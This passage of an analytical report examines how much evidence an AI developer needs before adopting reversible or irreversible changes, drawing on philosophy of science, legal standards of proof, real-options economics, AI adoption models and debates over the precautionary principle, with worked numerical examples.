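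Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and has to decide that the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered this objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

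Douglas's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns choices that scientists make before they have a probability to report. In her example, researchers compare cancer rates in laboratory animals given dioxin with rates in untreated animals, and they have to choose how big a difference counts as statistically significant. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and only a better experiment can reduce both errors. Drug regulators make a similar choice when they set the error rates they will tolerate in a trial. People who see only the final result don't know about these choices, so they can't correct for them.

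AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide which tests to run and whether a borderline answer counts as harmful. A stricter judge will find a higher rate of harm in the same model. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) concludes that deciding whether one evaluation is relevantly more informative than another requires a normative judgement when the evidence is incomplete. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, arguing that they cannot avoid such judgements in practice.

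Jeffrey's advice still seems right about the final step. An evaluator can leave the decision to someone else if it discloses the choices that went into the evidence. But the decision-maker need not be the developer. If most of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people, a developer that sets its own threshold would be tempted to use a small *L*.

### Standards of proof in law

In 1968, the legal scholar John Kaplan applied decision theory to courts, which also have to act on uncertain evidence. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* gives his rule that a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + *Dg*/*Di*), where *Dg* is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and *Di* is the harm of convicting an innocent one. This is the same threshold as before, with *Di* in place of *L* and *Dg* in place of *G*.

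*The Uncertainty of Proof* (Ligertwood, 1976) uses numbers to illustrate how the required probability depends on how bad each mistake is. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%, which might be what "beyond reasonable doubt" means. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the usual standard in civil cases.

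However, Ligertwood denies that criminal courts work like this. He imagines a burglary suspect during a wave of break-ins. If the suspect committed them all, acquitting him would do great harm. If he is innocent, a jury might decide that convicting him would do little harm, because he is unemployed and has a bad record. Under the formula, slight evidence could then be enough to convict him, which the law has never allowed. Criminal courts fix the standard in advance and apply it to everyone. Australian civil courts have been more flexible. In *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw*, a 1938 divorce case over alleged adultery, Justice Dixon held that the gravity of the consequences must affect whether a court is satisfied that something has been proved.

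The burglary example is a good reason not to let juries calculate, but a weaker reason to stop a developer from doing so when deciding about a change. Nobody has a right to have a model update judged by the same standard as every other update. Kaplow distinguishes trials about past acts from decisions about what to permit in future, such as licensing nuclear plants or approving drugs. When deciding what to permit, he thinks it makes sense to weigh harm and benefit directly. For instance, an examiner should be surer of a driver who wants to carry hazardous substances than of one who wants an ordinary licence. Adopting a change to an AI system is also a decision about what to permit.

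American courts explicitly consider reversibility when someone asks for a permanent injunction, an order that forbids or requires some conduct. Under the Supreme Court's test from a 2006 case, which Kaplow quotes, the person asking must show an irreparable injury, but that isn't sufficient. They must also show that money would be inadequate compensation, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction and that the public interest would not suffer.

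A standard of proof can also change what people submit for approval. Kaplow notes that drug approval rules affect which drugs companies try to develop. A developer that applied the threshold formula would give its teams a reason to improve their monitoring, since in the worked example shortening the lag from 25 weeks to 2 cuts the required probability from 67% to 17%. It would also give them a reason to exaggerate how quickly they would notice a fault.

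### When the numbers are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows *G*, *L* or the prior. Ligertwood points out that it is hard to put numbers on the consequences of a verdict, and Tribe argues in *Trial by Mathematics* that people have greatly exaggerated how useful mathematical methods are in legal proceedings. A developer's estimates of harm to millions of users are unlikely to be more precise than a court's.

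Rough numbers can be enough, though. As Jeffrey points out, a choice like this depends on the ratios between values, so the developer needs to know only how *L* compares with *G*. In the worked example, the ratio is 4 for the irreversible change and 0.2 for the one the developer can remove in two weeks. Suppose each ratio could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The threshold would then lie between 67% and 89% for the irreversible change, and between 9% and 29% for the removable one. A developer who thinks the change is 50% likely to be good should reject it if it is irreversible and adopt it if it is removable, wherever the thresholds fall in those ranges.

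This method stops working when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. If a developer knows only that *L* is between 10 and 10,000 times *G*, the threshold is between 91% and 99.99%, and a developer who is 99% sure can't tell whether that is enough. More testing may not settle the question. If an unacceptable model fails 1 prompt in 10,000 and the prior odds are even, Kaur's formula requires about 46,000 clean answers for the 91% threshold and about 184,000 for the 99.99% threshold. Kaur treats 100,000 as the feasible limit. The developer may also have no defensible prior, and many arguments for precaution start from that problem.

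Priors are easier to defend for routine changes. A company that has made 200 prompt edits and had to reverse 10 has some basis for thinking that about 95% of such edits are fine, although some of the other 190 may have faults that nobody noticed. It has no such record for the first model of a new kind, so the prior will probably come from the team that built the model and wants to release it.

A developer that refuses to estimate harms and benefits still makes an implicit judgement about them when it decides. If it adopts an irreversible change while only 80% sure of it, it is acting as though the harm from a bad outcome would be at most four times the benefit of a good one. The developer and its critics can ask whether it believes that. Rudner similarly argued that scientists lose control of part of their method when they make these judgements unconsciously.

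Low thresholds are risky if a developer uses them repeatedly. The MIT notes raise the concern that a rule that works for one case may have different effects when a whole system applies it many times. Suppose a developer adopts ten changes that are each 20% likely to be good, which is enough when it can remove bad ones within two weeks. On average, two will gain 50 each and eight will lose 10 each, for a net gain of 20. But if each faulty update also does 5 units of damage to users' trust, which the developer forgot to count, the ten changes together lose 20.

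## When waiting for more evidence pays

So far this report has compared making a change now with never making it. A developer can usually also wait, learn more and then decide. Economists have studied the option to wait since the 1970s, first for forests and factories and more recently for AI. Their work tests the proposal's premise that useful evidence will arrive in time to act on it.

### A change that can wait

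Suppose an irreversible change has a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 120. Making the change now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12 on average, so a developer who had to choose between now and never should go ahead.

Now suppose that the developer could learn whether the change is good by waiting three months, and that the delay would reduce the gain by a tenth, to 90. If the change turned out to be bad, the developer would drop it and lose nothing. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.6 × 90, or 54, more than four times that of going ahead now.

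Waiting is no longer better if the developer can limit the loss from a bad change to 10 by undoing it. Going ahead then has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10, or 56, so the developer should make the change immediately and reverse it if it turns out badly.

Some faults appear only when people use a system, so the developer can't find them by holding the change back. The developer could instead give the change to 2% of users for the first three months. If the change is good, those users get the full benefit and everyone else gets it three months late, for a total gain of 90.2. If it is bad, the developer suffers only 2% of the loss, or 2.4, even though nobody can undo the change. This option is worth about 53, almost as much as learning whether the change is good without exposing anyone to it.

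| Option | If the change is good | If the change is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an irreversible change now | +100 | −120 | 12 |
| Wait three months and learn the truth | +90 | 0 | 54 |
| Make a reversible change now | +100 | −10 | 56 |
| Try an irreversible change on 2% of users | +90.2 | −2.4 | 53 |

The possibility of waiting also raises the evidence threshold. Let *W* be the amount lost by delaying a good change, with *p* and *L* as before. If waiting will reveal the truth, acting now is better only when:

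*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

The threshold is therefore *L*/(*W* + *L*). This is the earlier formula with the loss from delay in place of the whole gain, and delaying a good change usually loses much less than giving it up. For the irreversible change in the example, the threshold is 120/130, or about 92%, compared with 55% if the choice were now or never. For the reversible change, it is 50%. A developer who is 60% sure that a change is good should therefore wait if it is the irreversible one and go ahead if it is the reversible one.

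### The price of giving up an option

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the idea in 1974. They showed that an authority that expects to learn more should be slower to build on wild land than one that expects to learn nothing. This holds even if the authority doesn't mind taking risks, because waiting may let it make a better decision. Claude Henry, a French economist, reached a similar conclusion the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. He showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible choices too often. In the example, such a planner would see an average gain of 12 and go ahead.

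OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is an opportunity to learn. In the example, if the developer waited three months and learned nothing, the change would have an expected value of 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 120, or 6. Learning the truth would raise the expected value to 54, so the information is worth 48.

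Other economists approached the problem from finance. A stock option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and using the option means giving it up. An opportunity to invest is similar, because a firm that builds a factory today pays for the factory and also gives up the chance to decide later. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated how much that chance could be worth and found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until the benefits of an irreversible project are twice its cost.

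In the standard version of this model, the cost is fixed and the firm should invest once the benefits reach *β*/(*β* − 1) times the cost. *β* is the solution greater than 1 of:

½*σ*²*β*(*β* − 1) + *μβ* = *r*

Here *σ* measures how much the project's value fluctuates, *μ* is its average growth rate and *r* is the firm's discount rate. If the value fluctuates by 20% a year with no average growth, and the firm discounts at 4%, *β* is 2 and the benefits must be twice the cost. If the fluctuations double to 40%, the benefits must be about 3.7 times the cost. The same relationship applies to AI, although the multiples don't carry over directly because nobody can track the value of an unreleased model as they might track the price of oil. The more a developer's opinion of a change is likely to move in the near future, the more it should require before making the change irreversible.

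Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought this approach to a wide audience in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Fisher (1997) notes in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that economists then asked how it relates to the older work on forests. The two approaches are closely related but measure different things. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the amount that the right to wait adds to the value of acting now, which is 54 − 12 = 42 in the example. Arrow and Fisher's is the value of the information alone, or 48. The difference of 6 is the average loss from the delay.

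### Why only bad news matters

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argues that an investor should commit to an irreversible project only if the expected loss from delay exceeds the expected loss from a mistake. The expected loss from a mistake is the probability that news will soon reveal that committing was a mistake, multiplied by the average size of that mistake. In the example, delay loses 10 if the change is good, or 6 on average. The expected loss from a mistake is 0.4 × 120, or 48, so the developer should wait. If the developer can cap the loss at 10, the expected loss from a mistake is only 4, so it should act.

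This rule doesn't depend on the size of the possible gain. Suppose a good change would gain 200 instead of 100, and delay still reduced that gain by 10. Acting now would be worth 72 and waiting 114. Both values are higher than before, but waiting is still better by 42. If the gain stayed at 100 and the possible loss rose from 120 to 170, acting now would be worth −8 and waiting would still be worth 54, so the difference would grow to 62.

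This is because someone who has already committed benefits from good news anyway. Information is useful to someone still deciding only if it might change the decision, and here only bad news could. The economist Maoz credits this "bad news principle" to the published 1983 version of Bernanke's paper.

The average value of a project is therefore a poor guide to whether to commit now. A small gain with no risk is worth taking immediately, while the change that is worth 72 today should wait. So to justify an irreversible release, a developer has to show both how much good the model might do and how much of that good a delay would lose.

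### When waiting teaches too little

As Bernanke points out, uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon doesn't affect the decision. Even deep uncertainty about a model's effects is a reason for delay only if someone has a way of reducing it. Under the same rule, a developer that expects to be just as unsure in three months should compare 12 for acting now with 6 for acting later, and act now.

Real tests give some information, but not perfect information. Suppose the developer uses the three months to run a test that 90% of good changes pass, and makes the change only if it passes. If 5% of bad changes also pass, waiting is worth about 46. If 60% of them pass, it is worth about 20, still more than the 12 for acting now. But if 85% pass, it is worth only about 8, and the developer would do better to act now. Anyone who wants to hold up a change for months of testing should therefore have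 to show that the tests can distinguish good changes from bad ones.

New evidence is also worth less to someone who already has a lot. In Bernanke's illustration, each observation adds a marble to an urn, and the share of white marbles represents the investor's confidence. If 6 of 10 marbles are white, adding a black one reduces confidence from 60% to about 55%. If 600 of 1,000 are white, adding a black one makes almost no difference. A developer with a long record of routine prompt edits therefore has little to learn by delaying another one.

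Delay may also reduce the gain from a change. In the example, waiting is the better choice until the delay removes 80% of the gain. Few product improvements lose that much value from waiting, but a fix for a security hole that attackers are already using might lose most of its value within days.

Expecting more evidence doesn't always favour caution. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that Arrow, Fisher and Henry's conclusion doesn't hold in general when the first decision is a matter of degree, such as how much to build. Someone who expects to learn more might then do either more or less of the irreversible thing now, depending on how the payoffs curve. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when a land developer can choose any amount of building rather than all or none.

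A simpler case shows how the prospect of learning more can weaken the argument for taking a precaution now. Suppose a fault has a 40% chance of occurring and would do 120 units of harm, and a safeguard against it costs 20 today. If no warning will come, the safeguard is worth buying because it prevents 48 units of harm on average. But if the developer expects a reliable warning and could still install the safeguard then for 25, waiting costs only 10 on average (0.4 × 25). Spending on a safeguard is also irreversible, so the prospect of better information is a reason to delay it.

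### Whether anyone can learn without using the system

The case for delaying AI depends heavily on where the evidence will come from. Two economic models of social harm lead to quite different conclusions because they are based on different assumptions about its source.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, the damage in each sector that uses it will be proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that there won't be one, however few sectors have switched.

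Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least harm. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the chance of a disaster is 20%, the disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Twenty years without a disaster would reduce the chance to about 8%, and forty years to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

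Surprisingly, society should adopt a better technology more slowly when the damage it might do would exceed what it produces. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful. Another is that when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little of it. When the potential damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

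The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about the numbers. They also assume that society learns just as quickly whether or not it uses the technology.

Gans (2024) drops that last assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In this two-period model, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the planner learns nothing if there is no adoption.

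If the planner can reverse adoption, the chance to learn from it favours adopting sooner. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period but does 3 units of damage per period if harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 33%. A planner who learns from adoption should accept a chance of up to about 49%, even though this means an expected loss in the first period, because they can stop in the second if AI proves harmful.

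If adoption is irreversible, the result depends on how likely the planner initially thinks harm is. With the same numbers, a planner who thinks there is a 30% chance of harm would adopt AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn. If adoption would reveal whether AI is harmful, that planner should start with only about 59% of the economy, because adoption can't be undone. A planner who thinks there is a 35% chance would reject AI if there were nothing to learn, but should otherwise start with about 46% of the economy to find out whether AI is harmful.

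Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", where researchers can find the harm without anyone adopting the technology. The prospect of lab learning never speeds up adoption, and it slows an optimistic planner when adoption is irreversible. Gans thinks this model suits products such as drugs and building materials, which behave in tests much as they do in use. It suits AI less well where the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless at first and change people's behaviour only after wide deployment.

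The disagreement matters for small rollouts, because the earlier example assumed that 2% of users would be enough to reveal any fault. If they had only a 2% chance of revealing it, as in Gans's model, the rollout would be worth about 7 instead of 53, and the developer would do better to release the change to everyone. The rollout beats an immediate release as long as it has at least a one-in-eight chance of exposing a bad change. A rollout to 2% of a large company's users would easily have that chance if the fault affects one conversation in a thousand, because those users have so many conversations. It may not if the harm appears only when most people in a profession rely on the same model.

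### A firm's profit and everyone else's losses

A firm deciding when to adopt AI for its own use faces a similar problem. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. Deployment earns money immediately, but the firm can't recover what it spends, and the installed system captures only part of any later improvement in AI. A pilot costs less and earns nothing, but the firm learns how to use AI. If the firm waits, it spends nothing but doesn't learn anything about its own work.

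In one of Tewari's examples, a firm expects AI to become 80% more capable. If its system would gain only a fifth of that improvement, deploying now is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117. If the system would gain four fifths, deploying now is worth 0.358 and is the best choice. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay full deployment when the system is hard to upgrade. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs, so a polished demonstration that teaches it nothing lasting is not worth paying for.

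Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI and chose the numbers to illustrate the model. The model includes only the firm's own profit, and its irreversible loss is the money spent on installing software. It leaves out harm to customers or the public, so a firm could follow the model exactly and still release something harmful too early.

Acemoglu and Lensman show why this is likely. In their model, firms that bear only part of the damage from a disaster adopt the technology sooner than society should want, and sometimes in the wrong order, starting with uses that are profitable but dangerous. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its firms ignore would correct this. The tax would be higher in sectors less likely to be able to switch back, which applies the graded version of the proposal through prices. If regulators couldn't set a separate tax for each sector,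 they could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it had a longer safe record.

Competition makes the problem worse. In the example with the irreversible change, suppose a rival might take the whole gain while the developer waits. If the developer counts all 120 units of possible loss, it should still wait unless the chance of losing the gain this way is above 78%. But if 90 of those units would fall on other people and the developer counts only its own share, acting now is worth 48 to it, and it would go first if the chance were above 11%. Two developers that would both rather wait may then both rush because each expects the other to.

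Being overtaken by a rival matters much less to society than to the firm, because if the rival's product is as good, users get roughly the same benefit from a different company. The prospect of a rival releasing first is therefore usually a weak reason for the public to want a firm to hurry, even though it gives the firm a strong one. The public's reason is stronger when the rival would release a more dangerous system regardless, since holding back would then prevent little harm.

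Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask what a regulator should do when it doesn't know what a firm is learning. In their model, the firm privately learns whether a technology is harmful while developing it, and always wants to develop it at least as far as the regulator does. Development is irreversible. The regulator looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm learns.

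The regulator should charge the firm a fixed fee for taking part, leave further development untaxed, and set a hard limit on how far it can go. Below the limit, the regulator can rely on the firm to respond to bad news, because any news bad enough to stop the firm would also make the regulator want to stop. A tax that increased with each step of development might make the firm give up when continuing would be better for everyone.

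The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the firm will continue as long as it is 60% sure that the technology is safe, while society would want 90%. Each month without a disaster could raise the firm's confidence, from 60% to 61% and then to 62%, so it would never have a reason to stop. In their model, the possible loss to society is unbounded without a limit. If the regulator is learning too, it should move the limit as its own confidence changes, which requires enough expertise to judge the evidence itself.

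*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), by the same two economists, extends their analysis to include learning from the passage of time as well as from development. A regulator sets a maximum scale for a firm's technology at each date and revises it as evidence comes in. The right maximum is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this limit gives society the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the firm knows and however little it cares about harm. A firm that goes slower than the limit doesn't weaken the guarantee, because whatever worries the firm should worry society at least as much.

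They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, a speed limit of this kind is the only rule that both provides that guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. This is useful because firms may not take a limit seriously if they expect the regulator to abandon it.

Such a speed limit resembles the proposal applied to a series of small steps, where each irreversible increase in scale is allowed only once there is enough evidence to justify it. But the proofs don't define "scale" for AI, which could be the computing power used in training, the number of users or the permissions given to agents. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limit, who should decide and how to enforce it. They also think, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs was premature, because people have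 learned a great deal about the benefits and dangers from continued scaling.

### When the system hardens in the meantime

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma that affects both waiting and learning by use. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

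Postponing a change to gather evidence can make the change harder. Suppose a developer is considering a new format for the facts that an assistant remembers about its users. Each month, more customers build software around the old format. In the worked example, the developer should act now if waiting would add more than 70 to the cost of making the change.

Learning by use can run into the same trouble, because the use that reveals a fault also makes people depend on the system, as some came to depend on GPT-4o. Gans sees a similar danger for whole approaches to building AI. By the time one approach proves harmful, it may have advanced so far that nobody can easily switch to a safer one. Nuclear power is a precedent, since military needs shaped early reactor designs and the industry then stuck with them. Gans suggests that governments fund research on approaches the market neglects, so that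 alternatives are available.

Collingridge advised preferring technologies that are easy to correct, because their effects are hard to predict. A small rollout follows this advice, because few people will depend on the change by the time the developer knows whether to keep it.

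## Precaution when the odds are unknown

The calculations so far all need at least a rough probability, and sometimes nobody can give one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes uncertainty, where people can't say how likely the outcomes are, from ignorance, where they don't know all the possible outcomes. A developer that gives a new kind of agent to millions of people may face both.

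The precautionary principle is the best-known advice for people who must decide without knowing the odds. It also bears on the proposal's third premise, that making a change is harder to undo than leaving things alone, because much of the debate about precaution is over whether leaving things alone is safe.

### Rio and Wingspread

At a United Nations conference in 1992, governments agreed in the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

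The "or" in "serious or irreversible" means that either condition is enough. A catastrophe that people could repair within ten years would qualify. Taken literally, the phrase also covers the permanent loss of something trivial. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) quotes a narrower French law of 1995, which covers only damage that is both large and irreversible, and only precautions that come at an acceptable cost.

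The Rio wording rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't specify which measures to take, so someone still has to decide which ones are cost-effective. It is also aimed at people who want to wait, which is easy to forget because people now mostly invoke precaution to stop things.

The *Wingspread Statement* went further. It came from a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists who met in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, and it places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. This passage mentions neither severity nor irreversibility. Someone proposing a one-day trial would carry the same burden as someone proposing a permanent change, so a supporter of the graded proposal can't simply adopt the Wingspread rule.

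### A rule that forbids every option

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that strong versions like this lead "in no direction at all", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. A country that refuses to build nuclear plants because nobody has proved them safe may burn more coal instead, and nobody has proved that safe either. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid nuclear plants, coal and every other option.

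A hypothetical AI case has the same structure. Suppose a chat assistant sometimes encourages people with eating disorders to eat less, and seriously injures five people a week this way. A filter gives each conversation a risk score from 0 to 100 and intervenes at 80. An engineer proposes intervening at 70, which might prevent four of the five injuries. It might also prevent none and only interrupt harmless conversations about food. The company considers those interruptions as bad as one more injury a week, and would notice the failure and restore the old setting within two weeks. A reviewer objects that there is no evidence for the change and asks for a 12-week study, which would settle whether it works.

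The total harm over those 12 weeks, counted in injuries, would be:

| Decision | If the new setting works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten the filter now | 12 | 62 |
| Study it for 12 weeks first | 60 | 60 |

Under the Wingspread rule, the engineer looks like the proponent and has to provide the proof. But running the assistant unchanged is also an activity that threatens health, so one could equally demand proof from whoever wants to keep running it. The rule gives no way to choose between these descriptions.

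The company can decide by comparing the possible mistakes. It loses 2 if it tightens the filter and this doesn't work, and 48 if it delays a tightening that would have worked. Tightening now is therefore better if the chance that it works is above 2/50, or 4%, so the company could decide even if it had no idea whether the chance was 10% or 90%. Not knowing the odds matters much less when one of the options is easy to reverse.

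Sunstein thinks it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster, as people do when they buy insurance. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes two narrower principles, which separate the ideas that the Rio text joins with "or". When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When an outcome could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

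The principle for irreversible harm largely avoids the problem of forbidding everything, because it recommends keeping an option open only when the option is worth what must be given up for it. It doesn't decide the filter case, though. The company can tighten the filter now and study it later, or study it first and tighten it afterward, but the health of people injured during the study can't be restored. The principle for catastrophes also needs an account of when the worst case should outweigh everything else.

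### When only the worst case counts

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered such an account in 2006. It starts from the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is far too cautious, because the worst outcome of crossing a road is death. Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet three conditions, which he borrowed from the political philosopher John Rawls. People must have no reliable information about how likely the outcomes are. They must care little about anything they could gain beyond the minimum the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that only realistic outcomes count.

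An electricity company deciding whether to let an AI agent control its grid might meet all these conditions. Suppose the present system works well, the agent would save a little money, and nobody knows how likely the agent is to black out a region. The company would lose little by refusing.

The filter case shows why the conditions are needed. The worst result of tightening the filter is 62 and the worst result of studying it is 60, so maximin on its own favours the study. The company would give up a chance to prevent 48 injuries in order to avoid a possible loss of 2. Gardiner's version doesn't recommend this, because the company cares a great deal about those 48 injuries.

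This answers Sunstein's objection, but only by making the principle apply less often. Gardiner's rule never forbids every option, because it compares the worst outcomes of each, including inaction. But where acting and waiting could both end in disaster, no option guarantees an acceptable minimum, so the rule doesn't apply. Many arguments about advanced AI are of this kind, since one side fears building a dangerous system and the other fears leaving development to someone more reckless.

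Scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to accept the requirement that threats be realistic, as Hopster observes, though they disagree about almost everything else. Without this requirement, anyone could block anything by inventing a terrible enough story.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that the rule matches our intuitions about the central cases, and suggests that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match them better. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* raises problems for versions of the principle that require caution even where a standard cost-benefit analysis would not. If avoiding a catastrophe always came first, a developer would have to accept any other harm, including hundreds of ordinary injuries, to make a remote catastrophe slightly less likely, and few people would agree to that.

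A less extreme approach gives the worst case extra weight without ignoring the rest. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) explains how to modify the usual arguments to support such views. Suppose the company puts 90% of the weight on the worst result and 10% on the best. Tightening the filter then scores 0.9 × 62 + 0.1 × 12 = 57, which is still better than the study's 60. The company would prefer the study only if it ignored the best result almost completely.

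### Holding both options to the same standard

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, defends a broader version. His book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* responds to the complaint that a weak precautionary principle is empty while a strong one refutes itself. Steel says any version must specify how bad the harm must be, how much people must know about it, and what precaution they should take. Under one version he favours, people would restrict or phase out an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way it could lead to catastrophe.

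Steel also requires the precaution to be proportional to the threat, and he divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

Suppose the company adopts a rule to prevent any serious injury that has a plausible mechanism. The rule recommends tightening the filter. But suppose it is also plausible that the tighter filter would cut off people in a crisis who have nobody else to talk to, and that some of them would come to serious harm. The rule would then also recommend against tightening the filter, so the company couldn't consistently use it to justify the change. The company could look for a better precaution, such as a filter that adds a helpline number and lets the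 conversation continue. Or it could require stronger evidence of harm, as long as it required the same of both options.

This is a better answer to Sunstein than Gardiner's, because it covers more cases and treats the harm from a precaution like any other harm. The company still has to decide what counts as plausible and how bad a harm has to be. People who disagree about these questions will still disagree about the filter, but neither side can demand proof from the other while exempting itself.

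### When the prospect of learning favours prevention

Economists have tried to justify precaution without special rules for unknown odds. Gollier, Jullien and Treich imagine two societies that use a possibly toxic product. The societies agree on how likely it is to be harmful, but one expects research to reveal more about the damage. The economists ask whether that society should use less of the product in the meantime.

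The damage depends on how much of the product has accumulated. If people consume *c*₁ now and *c*₂ later, and a fraction *δ* of the first amount stays harmful, the later damage is *x*(*δc*₁ + *c*₂), where *x* is the unknown toxicity. Asbestos and carbon dioxide work roughly like this.

The prospect of research gives a society reasons both to use a product more freely today and to use it less. A society that will know more later can manage the product better, so it has less need to make sacrifices today. But it will also use much more of the product after good news than after bad, which makes its future less predictable. A society that likes to prepare for an unpredictable future will therefore use less of the product now.

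Which effect wins depends on how people value consumption. Let *v* be the wellbeing they get from it. Risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, and prudence, which measures how much people save when their future becomes riskier, is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. As Gollier and colleagues prove, the prospect of better information justifies more prevention now only if:

*P* > 2*A*

In a common model of wellbeing, *A* is *γ*/*c* and *P* is (*γ* + 1)/*c*, so the condition reduces to *γ* < 1. This means halving what people have must make an extra unit less than twice as valuable to them.

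That may well be false. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of *γ* from 0.1 to 100, and note that it would take a value of about 30 to explain the high returns on shares. They call their conditions restrictive but plausible.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for prevention when the condition holds. In one of their simulations, *γ* is 0.5 and research will move the probability of the worse damage from 50% to either 30% or 70%. People who expect this research consume 4 units now, compared with 10 if they expect to learn nothing. If they also can't remove the product faster than it decays naturally, they consume less than 2. When *γ* is 2, the prospect of learning and irreversibility have opposite effects, so together they can either raise or lower present consumption.

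The result also depends on what is irreversible. If people can't recover the money they spend on prevention, the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay spending it, as in the earlier example of the safeguard. The economist Charles Kolstad found the same in a model of pollution control.

All this concerns how much people expect to learn, and it still relies on probabilities. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, list another effect that addresses unknown odds directly. Ambiguity aversion, a preference for gambles with known odds, may also support precaution. But it can just as easily protect a harmful status quo. The company in the filter example may know from complaints how many people the present setting injures, and know nothing about the new one. If it simply disliked unknown odds, it would keep the present setting despite the known injuries. *Philosophical foundations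 for worst-case arguments* gives this worry some support by arguing that avoiding risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than avoiding ambiguity.

### Whether standing still is safe

The proposal's third premise is usually true of the choice itself, since a developer that waits can nearly always act next month, but it is often false of the harm people suffer during the wait. Sunstein mentions a collection of cases in which governments responded too slowly to real risks, including asbestos and sulphur dioxide. Officials who waited for better evidence about asbestos could still regulate it later, but that did not help workers who had already inhaled it.

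People tend to overlook this kind of harm. Sunstein attributes this to loss aversion, people's tendency to dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. They would see harm from a new filter as a loss the company caused, but would see the injuries the company failed to prevent as part of normal business.

There is evidence that people favour whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service of the other group. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

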